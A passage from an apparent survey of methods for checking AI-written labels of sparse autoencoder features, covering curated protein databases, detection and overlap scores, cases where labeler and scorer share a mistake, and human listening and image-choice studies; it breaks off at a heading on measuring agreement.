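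The team used the same scoring method to compare ways of showing examples to the labeler, but with SAE features, whose meaning nobody knew in advance. Besides the faces, they used tissue images from patients with head and neck cancer and satellite images from ten European countries. The table shows average F1 scores for GPT-4.1's labels. The activation cutoff is the percentile above which the team drew the activating examples.

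| Setting | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 activating example | 48.2% | 64.3% | 63.4% |
| 24 activating examples | 60.9% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Examples arranged in two grids | 59.9% | 67.9% | 69.4% |
| Examples shown as separate images | 56.1% | 69.6% | 71.1% |
| Best activation cutoff | 80th percentile (65.0%) | 40th percentile (69.9%) | 50th percentile (71.2%) |
| No contrast images | 62.0% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
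| Random contrast images | 65.9% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| Generated contrast images | 67.2% | 60.5% | 65.2% |

More examples helped on all three collections, but no single configuration was best on all of them. The generated contrast images, which show the same picture with the feature turned up or down, worked well for faces, where a generator can remove a hat and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. For a satellite image of open water, it isn't clear what the same image without the water would look like. A team that used the best contrast setting for faces on tissue would have scored about eight points lower than with random images.

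Examples that activated a feature very strongly helped with faces but not with the other two collections. One tissue feature appeared to respond to pale staining. Empty slides may activate such a feature most because they are pale, but a labeler given mostly empty slides will not produce a label about staining. The generated faces contain few such outliers.

The best configuration depended on the labeler. When the smaller model Qwen3-VL-8B labeled the same faces, random contrast images (66.9%) beat generated ones (64.7%), the reverse of the result for GPT-4.1. Contrast images also mattered more for Qwen, whose labels scored 52.9% without them, barely better than guessing. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, since the team estimated that threshold at 0.6 points for faces. Anyone working with a new kind of data or a new labeler will probably need to repeat the comparison, ideally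 with some known attributes among the features.

### Curated databases

For proteins, the best sources of known answers are databases where experts have recorded the functions of particular proteins and of particular positions within them. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) compared SAE features from a small version of the protein model ESM-2 with 433 kinds of annotation in one such database, Swiss-Prot. For each feature, they found the annotation that agreed with it best on 25,000 proteins. They counted the match if its F1 was above 0.5 on both those proteins and another 25,000.

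Simon and Zou first had to adapt F1, because many features respond to only a small part of what an annotation covers. One feature was active on two positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain, a section of protein hundreds of amino acids long. It never responded to anything else in the 45 test proteins with this domain, but it covered only 1.1% of the annotated positions, so its ordinary F1 would have been about 0.02. Simon and Zou instead counted a domain as found if the feature was active anywhere inside it, which raised the share found to 100%.

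In the best layer, 2,548 of 10,240 features matched an annotation, and the matches covered up to 143 different concepts. At most 46 individual neurons per layer had a match. As a control, the team trained new SAEs on a copy of ESM-2 with scrambled weights. None of these SAEs' features matched a biological concept, but hundreds still matched a single amino acid. A label that only names an amino acid is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned any biology.

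An F1 score above 0.5 doesn't guarantee that the matching annotation is the right label. Three features matched the barrel-shaped part of one family of receptors, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the first was specific to that family. The other two responded to barrel-shaped proteins more generally, so the database's label is too narrow for them. Setlur and colleagues found features that shared a database label but responded to different local shapes of the protein chain, so that label was too broad for each of them.

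Since Swiss-Prot concepts covered less than 20% of features across the layers, Simon and Zou also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write descriptions for 1,200 features. For each feature, Claude received database entries for about 40 proteins, along with how strongly each protein activated the feature and at which positions. To test each description, they had Claude use it to predict the feature's highest activation in other proteins from their database entries. The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72. The descriptions worked almost as well for features that matched Swiss-Prot poorly as for those that matched it well.

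This is good evidence that the descriptions pick out the right proteins, but much weaker evidence about positions, because Claude predicted only one number per protein.

A database is a poor test of labels that were written with its help. Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, also used Claude to label protein features. According to MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, Claude compared the features with each protein's known family, function and location in the cell, then described them in plain English. If the labels come from these annotations, agreement between the two doesn't show that the labeler is reliable. A fair test has to withhold the annotations that contain the answer, or check claims that the labeler could not have copied.

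Jedryszek and Crook came closer to this with Boltz-1. They split each description into a claim about the amino acid and a claim about its context, such as "binds zinc", then checked whether the feature was active at annotated zinc sites more often than expected. The result depends heavily on how the expected rate is calculated. Suppose a sample of 100,000 amino acids includes 2,000 cysteines, and 300 of these are the sample's only zinc-binding sites. If a feature responds to cysteines at random, 15% of its activations will be at zinc sites. Zinc sites make up 0.3% of all amino acids, so the feature looks 50 times enriched, but it isn't enriched compared with other cysteines because it doesn't respond to zinc binding.

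Jedryszek and Crook made the second comparison. For the 17 features whose examples their judge had found coherent, all the claims about amino acids held up, but only 11 of 16 testable claims about context did. Most of the failures were for features that responded to one amino acid nearly everywhere, at varying strengths. Two of six context claims held up for these features, compared with nine of ten for features active only in narrow contexts. The labeler was given the positions with strong activity, and may have inferred from them a context that the feature didn't require.

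A correct description can fail a check. Some annotations are so rare that even a true claim may not reach statistical significance, and others are missing. Simon and Zou found a feature that marks the Nudix box, a short pattern found in certain enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had this annotation in Swiss-Prot. The remaining protein lacked the annotation, but a second database, InterPro, confirmed that it contained the pattern too.

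Gaps of this kind can make a perfect label look bad. Suppose a feature is active at every true site and nowhere else, but the database records only a fraction q of the sites. Of the feature's activations, only q will then count as correct, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2q}{1+q}$$

The label still scores 0.89 at q = 0.8, but at q = 1/3 it scores 0.5 and no longer passes Simon and Zou's cutoff. Poorly studied proteins are the most likely to have such gaps, and new labels would be most useful for them. An unmatched activation should therefore count as unknown until someone has looked in a second database or checked the protein in a laboratory.

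Combining several kinds of annotation reduces the problem. In Setlur and colleagues' study of ESM-2, InterPro labels for whole proteins were statistically associated with about 56% of features. Adding labels for individual positions, recurring sequence patterns, location in the chain and local shape raised the share to 87–95%, depending on the layer. These associations can be quite weak, so the figures don't mean that nearly all the features have good labels.

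A label that agrees with a database on one set of organisms may fail on others. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, had identified a feature for prophages, which are viral genomes embedded in bacterial DNA. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, includes a test of this feature on other genomes. The feature was active exactly where the prophages were in some genomes, but noisy or active in the wrong places in others. Its average score was 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, not far below the 0.680 of a classifier trained on Evo 2's activity. The label "prophage" is therefore useful on average but would be risky to rely on for a single genome.

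### What the labeler can perceive

All these tests measure the ability to perceive what is in the examples together with the ability to work out what they have in common. Perception is worth testing separately because a labeler can't name a property it can't perceive. Paek and colleagues wrote in 2025 that audio models could not yet characterize SAE features as robustly as language models do for text, so they measured pitch, loudness and brightness with software instead of using an AI labeler. They based this judgment on surveys of the field, and audio models have improved since.

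A judge can score well while using only a small part of the evidence. Jedryszek and Crook compared their AI judge with a simple rule that looked only at which amino acids were highlighted. Over 5,640 trials, the rule found the odd one out 36.3% of the time and the judge 34.3%. Of the 17 features that passed with the judge, 16 also passed with the rule. The judge could also see nearby database annotations but seems to have made little use of them, possibly in part because it was prompted to start from the amino acids. Jedryszek and Crook suggest a better test, in which the odd one out has the same amino acids as the other examples and only the context differs.

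The same idea works for other kinds of data, such as audio. To test whether a labeler can distinguish pitches, researchers could give it pairs of clips that differ only in pitch and ask which is higher. They could test consonants with recordings of one speaker saying "ba" and "pa", and counting with recordings of two or three knocks. The clips should be as short and heavily edited as those in the real pipeline, since a labeler may recognize a vowel within a sentence but not in a clip containing only that vowel.

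The results give a rough idea of which labels to trust. Suppose a labeler recognizes a property in 60% of single clips and writes the correct label if it recognizes the property in at least three of five. If its mistakes on different clips are independent, it will get the label right 68% of the time. At 90% per clip this rises to 99%, and at 30% it falls to 16%. Real mistakes are rarely independent. A labeler that classifies every "ba" as a man speaking will make the same mistake however many clips it is given.

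## Scoring labels automatically

A labeler that misperceives its examples can still write a plausible label, so every label needs a test. Because there are thousands of features, researchers usually test the labels with another AI model or a formula. They use the term "interpretability score" for very different measures, and a label can do well on one and badly on another.

### Detection

For a detection score, the scorer rates how well each activating and contrast example fits the label. Researchers often summarize the ratings as AUROC. If the m activating examples get ratings s⁺ and the n contrast examples get ratings s⁻, then

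$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i^+ > s_j^-] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i^+ = s_j^-]\right)$$

This is the share of pairs that the scorer ranks correctly, with ties counting half. Only the order of the ratings matters, so a scorer that rates every activating example only 3 out of 10 and every contrast example 2 still gets a perfect score of 1.

Balanced accuracy requires a cutoff. It is the average of the share of activating examples rated above the cutoff and the share of contrast examples rated below it. If the scorer answers only yes or no, AUROC and balanced accuracy are equal.

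Some studies use plain accuracy, the share of answers that are right. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the interpretability score in SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, this way. Plain accuracy depends on the proportion of activating examples. If only one test example in ten is activating, a scorer that always answers "no" has a plain accuracy of 0.90 but a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

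A variant called fuzzing tests whether a label identifies the right words within a passage. The scorer receives passages with some words marked and decides whether the marked words fit the label.

Detection scores are a poor guide to how often a label would be wrong in ordinary data, because the test contains a far higher proportion of activating examples. Suppose a feature is active in one of every 1,000 clips, and its label fits 90% of the active clips and 10% of the rest. Balanced accuracy is 0.90. But in a collection of 100,000 clips, the label fits 90 active clips and 9,990 inactive ones, so the feature is active in fewer than 1% of the clips the label fits.

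### Correlation and overlap

OpenAI's 2023 method, called simulation, uses the correlation between the scorer's token-by-token predictions p and the real activations a:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(p_i - \bar{p})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2}}$$

This method uses the strength of each activation, unlike a yes-or-no test. It also takes more compute, and a few very strong activations can dominate the result.

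A label can get a high simulation score even when its feature responds to several unrelated things. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) measured this with a score called purity. They ranked passages by how strongly each activated a feature and had an AI model judge which ones fit the label. Purity is high if the passages at the top of the ranking all fit. In one published set of neuron labels, the 10% of labels with the highest simulation scores had lower purity than the set as a whole.

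They also had the AI model write new passages from each label and checked whether these activated the feature. One feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". The label scored well on existing passages, but passages written from it did not reliably activate the feature.

If a dataset already has annotations, researchers can skip the scorer and measure how well a feature's activity overlaps with an annotated concept. Let A be the set of inputs on which the feature is active and C the set of inputs that contain the concept. Three common measures are

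$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|}, \qquad \mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

IoU stands for intersection over union. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the difference with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that responds to pets.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
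| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If a feature responds to pets, the labels "pet" and "animal" get the same recall, and "pet" and "dog" get the same precision. Only IoU is highest for "pet" alone. All three metrics require complete annotations, and none can be used to score a label that the annotators never considered.

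### Two sanity checks

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests for any score. They started with neurons and directions whose matching concepts they knew, and with a record of which inputs contained each concept. In the missing-labels test, they erased a random half of the positive records, as if the label were too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they doubled the number of positive records by adding false ones, as if the label were too broad. A useful score should drop in both tests.

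They tried 18 scores on image and language models and on simulated neurons that matched their concepts perfectly. A score passed if, in every test, it dropped noticeably for more than 90% of neurons. The table shows how often some of the scores dropped for real neurons.

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
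| Plain accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | no |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
| Correlation, strongest and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |

Cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve also passed. The latter is closely related to the purity score in *FADE*. AUROC and balanced accuracy, the usual detection scores, failed because they barely change when a label for a rare feature is too broad.

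The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a feature is active on a share p of inputs, and its label fits all of those plus an equal number of others. The label then wrongly fits a share p/(1 − p) of the inactive inputs, and balanced accuracy falls from 1 to

$$1 - \frac{p}{2(1-p)}$$

If a feature activates on a fraction p of inputs, and its label fits all of those plus an equal number of others, the label's balanced accuracy depends on p. At p = 0.2 it is 0.875, clearly below a perfect score of 1. At p = 0.001 it is 0.9995, although half of the inputs that fit the label don't activate the feature. Many SAE features are at least this rare. IoU falls to 0.50 and F1 to 0.67 whatever p is.

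The choice of inputs matters as much as the scoring formula. Correlation passed when the team computed it on all inputs, but failed when half of the inputs were among the strongest-activating and the rest were random. F1 also loses its advantage on samples like the 100 activating and 100 contrast images that Meissen and colleagues used. If the label wrongly fits a random contrast example with probability p = 0.001, it would wrongly fit only 0.1 of 100 such examples on average.

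Collecting more contrast examples makes a label's score more reliable, but only slowly. If a label fits none of 100 random contrast clips, it could still fit up to 3% of inactive clips, at the 95% confidence level. For a feature active in one clip out of 1,000, a 3% rate would mean that the label fits about 30 inactive clips for every active clip it fits.

A high detection score rules out a label that is unrelated to the feature, but not one that is far too broad. Checking only whether a label fits a feature's strongest examples is an even weaker test, because it measures recall alone, as Oikarinen and colleagues show.

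### Intruders and embeddings

The intruder test is the odd-one-out test that Paulo and Belrose ran without labels. Each trial used four passages that activated the feature, all from the same tenth of its activation range, and a fifth, the intruder, that activated other features but not this one. They highlighted the active words in the four passages and random words in the intruder, so that the highlighting wouldn't reveal which passage was the intruder.

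The human raters were 65% accurate overall and 78% accurate on passages from the top of the range. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic, ranked the 56 features in a similar order to the people, with a rank correlation of 0.85. People mostly did better than the model, so its scores underestimated how interpretable the features were.

Llama 3.1 8b found the intruder only 27% of the time, against 20% for guessing, and its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the human scores. The four larger models' scores had correlations of 0.77 to 0.84 with the human scores and 0.85 to 0.91 with one another. The closer agreement among the models could mean that they share habits that people don't, but the human scores were also noisier, because people saw only 10 to 20 trials per feature and the models saw 100.

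This is good support for using a strong language model to judge short text passages, but it is limited because Paulo and Belrose did the ratings themselves. It also doesn't show whether an audio model can replace a human listener.

Embedding similarity is much cheaper. An embedding model such as CLAP turns a label and a clip into vectors t and a, and the cosine of the angle between them measures how well they match:

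$$\cos(t, a) = \frac{t \cdot a}{\lVert t \rVert\,\lVert a \rVert}$$

Ranking activating and contrast clips by this number gives an AUROC without further judgment from an AI model. The same method works for pictures, using a model that links images and text.

This method is weak because one vector has to represent the whole clip. If a feature responds to a 40-millisecond consonant, most of the vector will describe the rest of the second. Paulo and Belrose had this problem with text when they tested whether activating passages were closer to each other than to contrast passages. AUROC was near 0.5, except at the top of the activation range, where it was 0.64 to 0.70. The correlation with human intruder scores was only 0.48. They suspect that their small embedding model gave too little weight to the active words.

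### Scores for a speech generator

In June 2026, Koriagin and colleagues studied CosyVoice3, a speech generator that receives written instructions and a transcript, followed by speech tokens. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on about 250 million tokens, then found the 20 positions where each feature was most active.

These positions determined what evidence the labeler, Gemini 3.0 Pro, received. If at least 80% of them were speech tokens, the team classed the feature as audio and gave Gemini one-second clips. If at most 20% were speech tokens, the team classed the feature as text and gave Gemini the text with the active token marked. The team classed features in between as mixed and gave Gemini both kinds of evidence.

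Gemini wrote a one-sentence label from the five strongest positions. To test the label, Gemini was given the weaker positions mixed with examples from other features, and it rated how well each one fit the label from 0 to 10.

In the layer the team studied most closely, only about 4% of features were mixed. The team scored all 668 of these, along with 668 text and 668 audio features. The last column of the table is calculated from the AUROC, as explained below.

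| Kind of feature | AUROC | Range over the layers scored | Pairs settled, if the rest are guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 0.921 | 0.90–0.94 | 84% |
| Audio | 0.653 | 0.65–0.72 | 31% |
| Mixed | 0.558 | 0.53–0.69 | 12% |

An AUROC of 0.653 means that the scorer ranks a random pair of clips correctly about 65% of the time. A scorer that ranked 31% of pairs correctly and ordered the other 69% at random would get the same result, because 0.31 + 0.69/2 is about 0.65.

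To see why this number can't tell a bad label from a scorer with poor hearing, let q be the share of pairs that the label would settle for a perfect listener, and h the share of those in which the scorer recognizes the sound. If the scorer guesses in all other cases, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{q\,h}{2}$$

An AUROC of 0.653 determines only the product qh, which is 0.306. This result could come from perfect labels and a scorer that recognizes 31% of the sounds, from a scorer that recognizes every sound and labels that settle 31% of pairs, or from rates of 55% for both. A muddled feature also lowers q, because no good label exists for it.

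The labels "Voiceless velar plosive /k/" and "Spoken /ing/ phoneme sequence" both scored 1.000, so the scorer can recognize at least some speech sounds in one-second clips. "The sound of human laughter" scored only 0.750, although laughter should be easier to recognize than a consonant. That label may be imprecise, but amplifying another feature labeled as laughter did make the model produce laughter. Scores for single features are also uncertain, because values such as 0.917 and 0.979 suggest that each test used only a dozen or so examples.

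Mixed features did worst, probably because one sentence had to cover both text and sound. Koriagin and colleagues found that many of them seemed to combine several properties. A few were clear, such as one for the word "middle", written or spoken, which scored 1.000.

### When labeler and scorer make the same mistake

A scorer's mistakes in identifying sounds lower a label's score only if they differ from the labeler's mistakes. Suppose the labeler always mistakes breath noise for rain. If a feature's ten activating clips contain breath noise and its ten contrast clips contain neither sound, the labeler will label the feature "rain". A scorer that makes the same mistake would match "rain" to the activating clips and not to the contrast clips, so the wrong label would score well.

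If the same model then scores the label, it marks all ten activating clips as "rain" and none of the contrast clips. The activating clip scores higher in all 100 pairs, so AUROC is 1. A scorer that recognizes both sounds would mark no clips as rain, so all 100 pairs would tie and AUROC would be 0.5.

| Label | Scorer that mistakes breath noise for rain | Scorer that recognizes both |
| --- | --- | --- |
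| "rain" (false) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "breath noise" (true) | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The first scorer also rejects the correct label. A team that wrote several labels per feature and kept the one with the best score would choose the false one. This would happen even if the model made the mistake in only some of the clips. If it mistook breath noise for rain in eight of the ten clips and recognized it in the other two, the false label would score 0.90 and the true one 0.60.

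Keeping separate clips for scoring, as in the CosyVoice3 study, doesn't stop the scorer from repeating the labeler's errors, because the model makes the same mistake on new clips. Nobody knows how much this raised the audio score of 0.653. Sounds the scorer missed could also have lowered it.

### Other scorers and harder tests

The obvious remedy is to score labels with a model from a different family than the one that wrote them. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, had Qwen and Mistral models write labels and test each other's. For each of eight language models, Delisle and Tan took 100 random SAE features and the 100 whose removal most damaged the model's predictions. They tested each feature's label on up to 50 activating and 50 contrast passages.

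They also tested the labels on harder contrast examples, which were passages where the feature was inactive but a feature with a similar direction was active. The average AUROC over the eight models for the random features in ordinary SAEs was as follows.

| Contrast examples | Qwen labels, Mistral scores | Mistral labels, Qwen scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Harder | 0.68 | 0.68 |

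Swapping the roles made little difference here, but harder contrast examples lowered the score by about 0.1, so a good part of the higher score came from telling a feature's passages apart from unrelated text.

Swapping the labeler and the scorer could matter much more for the high-damage features. In GPT-2, their average score against random contrast examples was 0.47 when Qwen wrote the labels and 0.67 when Mistral did. Labels that scored 0.47 would be useless, while labels that scored 0.67 would be about as good as many audio labels. Because the swap changes both models' roles at once, it can't show whether the labeler or the scorer caused the difference.

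Neither model scored its own labels in this study, so the study did not measure how much self-scoring inflates results. A fuller study would have both models score both sets of labels. If each model scores its own labels higher than the other model does, the labels probably contain mistakes or wording habits specific to the model that wrote them.

Models from different families can still make the same mistakes. Two audio models built on the same audio encoder, the part that turns sound into numbers, could both mistake breath noise for rain. A weaker outside scorer also makes its own errors. Puri and colleagues found that the smaller GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the passages that GPT-4o had rated as lacking the concept, but on only 45% of those that GPT-4o had rated as a partial match.

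Harder contrast examples can expose a shared mistake if they include the sound that the label wrongly names. If five of the ten contrast clips contained real rain, the false label "rain" would score 0.75 instead of 1.00, even with the scorer that confuses the two sounds. But someone has to suspect rain to include it. And if the scorer can't tell the harder clips apart, a correct label will score badly too.

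Researchers can shuffle labels to test whether the score depends on the label. They keep each feature's clips but give the scorer a label from another feature, which should bring AUROC down to about 0.5. If it stays well above that, the scorer may be using something else, such as a difference in loudness between activating and contrast clips. If every speech feature has the label "a man is speaking", shuffling labels among those features leaves the scores unchanged, which reveals the default label. Shuffling doesn't detect the mistake about rain, because the label "rain" would still score well on its own feature's clips and poorly on those of other features.

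Random directions help answer a separate question, whether a good score reflects anything the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values scored 0.88 on automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one. In another version, where random numbers determined when each feature was active, about 30% of features still scored above 0.7. Diwan and colleagues included random directions in their speech study for the same reason.

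The labels may still be correct despite these results, but a score of 0.88 means little without a random baseline's score on the same test. Audio studies should report both scores together.

### How much the pipeline moves a score

Even a score with good controls can change when researchers repeat the test with different text collections, as van der Ben and colleagues found. In their paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, they also varied other steps of the pipeline one at a time. They used two language models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B.

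Their main measure, the intraclass correlation, is the share of variation in the scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

An ICC of 1 means that every feature's score stays the same when the step changes, and values below 0.5 count as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. Each cell lists the Pythia value first and the Apertus value second.

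| What changed | Detection | Simulation | Fuzzing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text collection | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | 0.18 / 0.07 | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Labeler | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Rewording a label hardly changed its detection and simulation scores. This is reassuring, although the same model wrote and scored the new wordings. Fuzzing did poorly even on this test. Redrawing the ten passages from a feature's 100 strongest made detection and simulation scores almost useless for telling features apart.

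One feature got nearly the same label in all five draws. Its detection score was 0.650 every time, while its simulation score ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. The average simulation score across all Pythia features also varied, from −0.12 in one draw to 0.52 in another.

Average detection scores were much steadier, at 0.61 to 0.63. Each feature's score comes from yes-or-no answers on ten activating and ten contrast passages, so one changed answer moves it by 0.05. In each draw, feature scores typically varied by only 0.05 to 0.06 around their average. One or two answers can therefore decide whether a feature looks better or worse than most.

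Van der Ben and colleagues also found that the SAE's design accounted for at most 15%, and usually 3% or less, of the variation they attributed to the design, the text collection, the draw, the labeler and the wording. A slightly better score for a new kind of SAE may therefore be due to a lucky draw. Some of the variation between text collections is probably real, since a feature can have a clear meaning in one kind of text and not in another, but that doesn't explain the variation between draws from the same collection.

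They recommend repeating the whole procedure on several random draws and reporting the ICC and the overlap between the lists of best features. Their results come from text and a single scorer, Gemini Flash, so they don't show how much variation a different scorer would add. Audio scores are probably no steadier, since audio studies often use even fewer examples per feature. An average over 668 audio features can still be informative, but a score from a dozen clips is weak evidence that a particular label is right.

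## Asking people to listen and look

An automatic score depends on what the scorer can perceive, so researchers often ask people to check the labels independently. For sound and specialist images, such studies are few and small, and some measured something other than label accuracy.

### Three listening studies

Wu and colleagues tested their labeling system on a classifier's output neurons and also wanted to test it on inner neurons, which have no known correct labels. In a small first trial, they asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online tasks, to describe what a group of clips had in common. The workers were given instructions and examples, but the results were too poor to use. The team's explanation is that most people find it very hard to describe precisely what several sounds share.

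The researchers themselves listened to five strongly activating clips for each of 120 neurons, 10 drawn from each layer of the audio classifier AST. They wrote their own descriptions and rated the automatic ones from 1 to 5 on whether each accurately described most of the clips.

| Source of the description | Mean rating | Similarity to the human description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching sounds to listed concepts directly | 2.73 | 0.24 |
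| Matching captions to listed concepts | 3.24 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2's free summary | 3.49 | 0.72 |

Even the best method scored only half a point above the middle of the scale. Llama 2 had done worst on output neurons, but describing inner neurons may require words that aren't on a fixed list, and a summary can also mention several properties. The last column probably exaggerates the difference, because summaries and human descriptions are both full sentences, while listed concepts are words or short phrases. The three methods scored about the same on BERTScore, another similarity measure, ranging from 0.42 to 0.46.

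Researchers who rate their own system may rate it too generously. Wu and colleagues published their ratings along with the clips, so anyone can repeat the rating.

Singh and colleagues recruited 80 people to compare two methods of labeling MusicGen's features. One used Gemini, and the other used Essentia, a set of ready-made classifiers that tag music by genre, mood and instrument. Each participant heard three clips for each of ten features and picked the best of five labels. They also rated their confidence in each choice on a five-point scale and could add a label of their own. Mean confidence was 3.96 for the Essentia tags and 3.19 for the Gemini labels.

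Each method had 40 participants and 400 features, so each feature had one listener. This makes it impossible to calculate how well listeners agreed, and a low rating could come from a bad label or a distracted participant.

Confidence is also different from accuracy. The five options appear to have been candidate labels for the same feature, in which case no choice could be wrong. Broad tags may inspire more confidence because a listener can be sure that a hardstyle track is "electronic" without knowing what hardstyle is. If four of the five options had come from unrelated features, guesses would have been right 20% of the time, and the 400 answers per method would have measured accuracy to within about five percentage points, with no extra listening.

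The team had used CLAP scores to choose a version of Gemini. Flash 1.5, the oldest of the four versions they compared, scored best overall. It may have written the best labels, or newer models may have written more specific ones, which CLAP could easily undervalue because it reduces a whole clip to one vector. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that CLAP is a limited measure, and no listeners compared the four versions. Essentia's tags scored higher than Gemini's on both CLAP and participants' confidence, but both measures may favor short, general tags.

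Experts were much more positive about the 50 names they rated for Faisal and colleagues. The average was 4.29 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 2.13 for names of ordinary neurons. The experts also wrote their own labels. The paper doesn't report how many experts took part or how well they agreed.

The team picked the 50 features at random, but only from the 5,000 whose top clips were most alike as measured by CLAP. Suppose that 30% of an SAE's features are coherent, and that experts rate their names 4.3 on average and the other features' names 2.3. A random sample of all features would then average 2.9. A sample from a filtered pool in which 95% of features are coherent would average 4.2, even though no name had improved. The rating of 4.29 therefore applies to features that pass the filter and provides very little information about the others.

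Filtering may also have widened the gap between SAE features and neurons. The SAE had eight times as many features as the layer had neurons. If the team kept the top 5,000 of each, it discarded a much larger share of the SAE features.

In all three studies, people heard only clips that activated the feature, so they could not tell when a label was too broad, and even "a sound recording" would always deserve a perfect rating.

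### Forced choices between images

Image researchers have developed a stricter test, in which every answer is either right or wrong. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people images that activated part of an image model very strongly or very weakly, then asked them which of two new images would activate it more. The test measures whether people can grasp a feature from examples, without a label. Real photographs helped them more than synthetic images designed to produce high activations.

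Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the test with more than 1,900 crowd workers on 767 units (neurons or channels) from nine image models. Thirty people judged each unit. With real photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time, and they did no better on newer, larger models than on one from almost a decade earlier.

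Workers had to pass practice trials, and their 40 real trials included five extra ones with obvious answers to catch anyone not paying attention. The team rejected 57,310 of more than 130,000 responses. About 10,600 of these were rejected only because the worker had taken part before, so roughly a third of all responses failed for other reasons, such as wrong answers on the obvious trials or implausible speed. A study with one listener per feature cannot average out such responses.

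The 80% figure also depended on an easy choice between the images that activated the unit most and least in the whole collection. For two of the models, the team repeated the test with less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply, and the units people had understood best in the easy test were not reliably the ones on which they still did well.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found another problem with the method. They repeated the test on two of the models, replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. People should have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32.

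People could still see the weakly activating examples and use them to rule out the wrong answer. Three participants in Borowski and colleagues' study had already mentioned how much they relied on those images. The effect of this shortcut is large enough to reverse the ranking of two models. In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but ResNet-50 was 23 points above its own baseline and ViT-B/32 was 27 points above its own.

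People can also guess well without examples. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), participants predicted how covering part of an image would change a unit's activation. They were right 60% of the time without an explanation and 68% of the time with synthetic images that showed what the unit responds to. Only the eight-point difference is evidence that the explanation helped. Studies of labels need a similar baseline, which shuffled labels could provide.

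Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two other tasks. Participants saw a feature's top images with heat maps and either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image or described the feature in their own words. The team also asked the people who wrote descriptions how confident they were. The analysis covered 377 people and about 13,400 responses on six image models.

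People were most confident about the features of the model DINOv2, at 3.68 out of 5. Yet they located these features less accurately than those of any other model, and their descriptions of them agreed the least. This is a clear reason for caution about the MusicGen study, where confidence was the main result.

However, a pilot for the same study partly supports the MusicGen design. In the pilot, testing more features did more to stabilize a model's average than collecting more judgments per feature. Using one listener for each of 400 features is therefore a reasonable way to compare two methods on average, if the listeners' task has a right answer, but a poor way to find out which labels are wrong.

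Forced-choice experiments are expensive, even with images. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports that Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment cost $12,000. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in one model would cost about $25,000.

Testing sounds this way would take far longer than testing images. Each image trial had 18 examples and two test images, which a person can view in seconds. Playing 20 ten-second clips takes 200 seconds. With 30 listeners doing one trial each, that comes to 100 minutes per feature, or 667 hours for 400 features. An audio version would need fewer and shorter clips.

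### Measuring agreement

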